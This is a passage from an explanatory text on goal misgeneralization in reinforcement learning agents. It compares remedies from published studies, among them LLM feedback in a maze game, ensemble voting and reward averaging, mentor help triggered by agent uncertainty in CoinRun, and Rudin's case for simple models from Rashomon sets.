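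A language model can take over the person's role. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this in the maze game where the cheese lies in or near the top-right corner during training. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 300 sample runs. In 80 per cent of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, had the model judge 1,800 pairs of runs, and fitted a reward function to its preferences. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this reward.

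The method improved results for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could be. It made no difference with a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. One probable reason is that the agent was never trained in the new mazes, and in the original ones even a perfect cheese reward favours the same behaviour as a corner reward. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their agent in levels where the two goals differ.

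### Letting the members vote

Voting helps when classifiers make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent. Voting does not help when most of the classifiers share a mistake, as happened with the ensemble on the bird pictures. It can also fail when the models differ. An ordinary ensemble of Teney and colleagues' collage models failed completely, probably because only some of the models used the picture that mattered and the rest could outvote them.

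With policies, each vote also changes the situation in which the next vote takes place. Suppose a boat has a large rock straight ahead, with one harbour beyond it to the left and another to the right. One policy steers 30 degrees left toward one harbour, and another steers 30 degrees right toward the other. Both are competent, but averaging their steering angles sends the boat straight into the rock. The same can happen when the policies share a goal, if they pass the rock on opposite sides on the way to the same harbour.

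If the actions are separate moves that can't be averaged, one could pick a policy at random before every step. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, an agent that starts in cell 3 and switches at random between seeking the coin and seeking the right end wanders back and forth. Its expected return is about 1.8 under each goal's reward, although either policy alone would earn 9 on its own goal. Picking one policy at random at the start and keeping it would average 4.5 on each.

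Voting is more promising when all the policies have the same goal and make occasional mistakes in different states. The taxi policies may be an example, since the networks all learned by copying one optimal policy. But to know that a vote is safe, one has to know that the policies share a goal and pursue it in compatible ways.

Another option is to average the reward functions and have one agent plan for the average, as the prudent agent did. In the boat example, this agent would go round the rock to whichever harbour had the higher averaged reward. But the average depends on the scale of each function. Multiplying the right-end reward by ten does not change that goal, but it makes the average favour the right end much more. For the same reason, reward models that differ only in their random seed need a common scale before averaging. Votes among classifiers avoid this problem because each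 classifier's answer counts once.

### Asking when the members disagree

A classifier can also abstain when other good classifiers disagree about a case. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) connects this with learning from a person. The system requests a label whenever the cautious classifier would abstain, and otherwise uses the classifier's answer. The drawback is that a more cautious classifier refers more cases to a person. If it abstained whenever any member of the Rashomon set contradicted the baseline, the share of cases referred would equal the ambiguity, which was 44 per cent on the COMPAS data.

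Disagreement about actions is a less useful signal. The two grid policies that go right first or down first differ in most cells, and an agent that asked for help in each of those cells would waste its supervisor's time. A group of CoinRun agents that all run to the right-hand end would also agree with one another as they passed the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried a different signal, the uncertainty of a single agent. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and an expert with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the action whenever the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. One measure of uncertainty was the probability of the agent's most likely action, and they set the thresholds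 using the values this probability took in training.

Help always improved the results, but it usually came late. The agent most often asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for unusual observations, applied either to the game picture or to the agent's internal activity. The detector did better than the measures based on the agent's actions, but only about as well as asking at random. They suspect that random requests worked because many came early in the level.

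Late requests make sense if the agent has a wrong goal and isn't uncertain about it. An agent that seeks the right-hand end will pass a coin on a ledge and keep going, without being uncertain about what to do. Uncertainty about actions can show that an agent is unsure how to reach its goal, but it doesn't necessarily show that the goal is wrong.

To see how much the timing could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller that received the game picture called in the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the first agent's internal activity called in the expert 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges.

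Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the first agent's network does not represent the coin at all. That is plausible, but the second controller may have ignored information it did not need, since many coins lay on ledges. Trying to read the coin's position directly from the network's activity would be a better test. Repeating that test with other agents would also be useful, because the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese.

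Two reward functions could provide a better signal, since the coin function and the right-end function give different scores as soon as the agent reaches a misplaced coin. They also make it possible to ask a person less often. The person in the CoinRun experiment answered once and the answer applied to every later level, whereas Trinh and colleagues' expert had to step in each time.

### Choosing the simplest member

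Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. In a toy example, the best model is y = x + 0.01x³, with x between −1 and 1. The straight line y = x never differs from this curve by more than 0.01, so a set large enough to contain every function within 0.02 of the curve also contains the line.

Her practical case is strong for noisy data. When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple model. The simple model also let her team discuss the results with power engineers, whose comments helped the team correct problems in the data.

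Rudin adds that problems without noise may not have the Rashomon effect to the same extent. CoinRun's reward has no noise, so it doesn't follow from her argument that a simple goal must fit the training there, but the very simple goal "go right" does fit it.

It is also the wrong goal. A simple credit model that is nearly as accurate as the best one will serve a lender nearly as well, as long as the borrowers stay similar, but a simple goal that earns full reward in training may earn nothing once the coin moves. Armstrong and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to training's tendency to select the simplest goal that fits the data. The collage models showed a similar tendency when they learned to rely on the handwritten digit.

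Preferring complex rules would be no better, because the intended rule is sometimes the simple one. Teney and colleagues point out that recognizing birds robustly requires attention to shape rather than background texture, but that for traffic signs it may be sensible to prioritize colour or texture. The right feature depends on the task, and it can't be identified from data in which the features coincide.

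Simplicity is more useful for making candidates readable than for choosing among them. Researchers can now list all the good sparse decision trees for some data sets, and an expert can reject the ones that make no sense. A designer with a similar list of simple goals could cross out "go right" immediately. The pair of pictures in the CoinRun experiment did this job for two candidates, but a method that produced the full list for a trained agent would also have to handle equivalent reward functions and unknown planners.

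### Which tools need goals

Most of these tools can do something useful with policies alone, but they do more with candidate goals.

| Tool | With a set of policies | With a set of candidate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Search for disagreement | Can find agents that act differently in chosen new situations | Can find different things the designers may have meant |
| Voting | Can correct occasional mistakes if the policies share a goal | Can average the rewards, once someone has fixed their scales |
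| Asking for help | Can flag disputed actions, including harmless ones | Can flag situations where the goals conflict |
| Choosing the simplest | Can give a policy that is easier to inspect | Can give a goal that people can read, but not necessarily the intended one |

Designers who can correctly score an agent's behaviour in the new situations may not need a list of goals. They could train a varied set of policies, test each one in those situations and keep the best, much as DivDis keeps the best head. Minimax regret training also relies on correct rewards in the new levels. The CoinRun method is for cases where no such reward is available but a person can still recognize success in a picture. In those cases, designers need explicit candidate goals to choose from.
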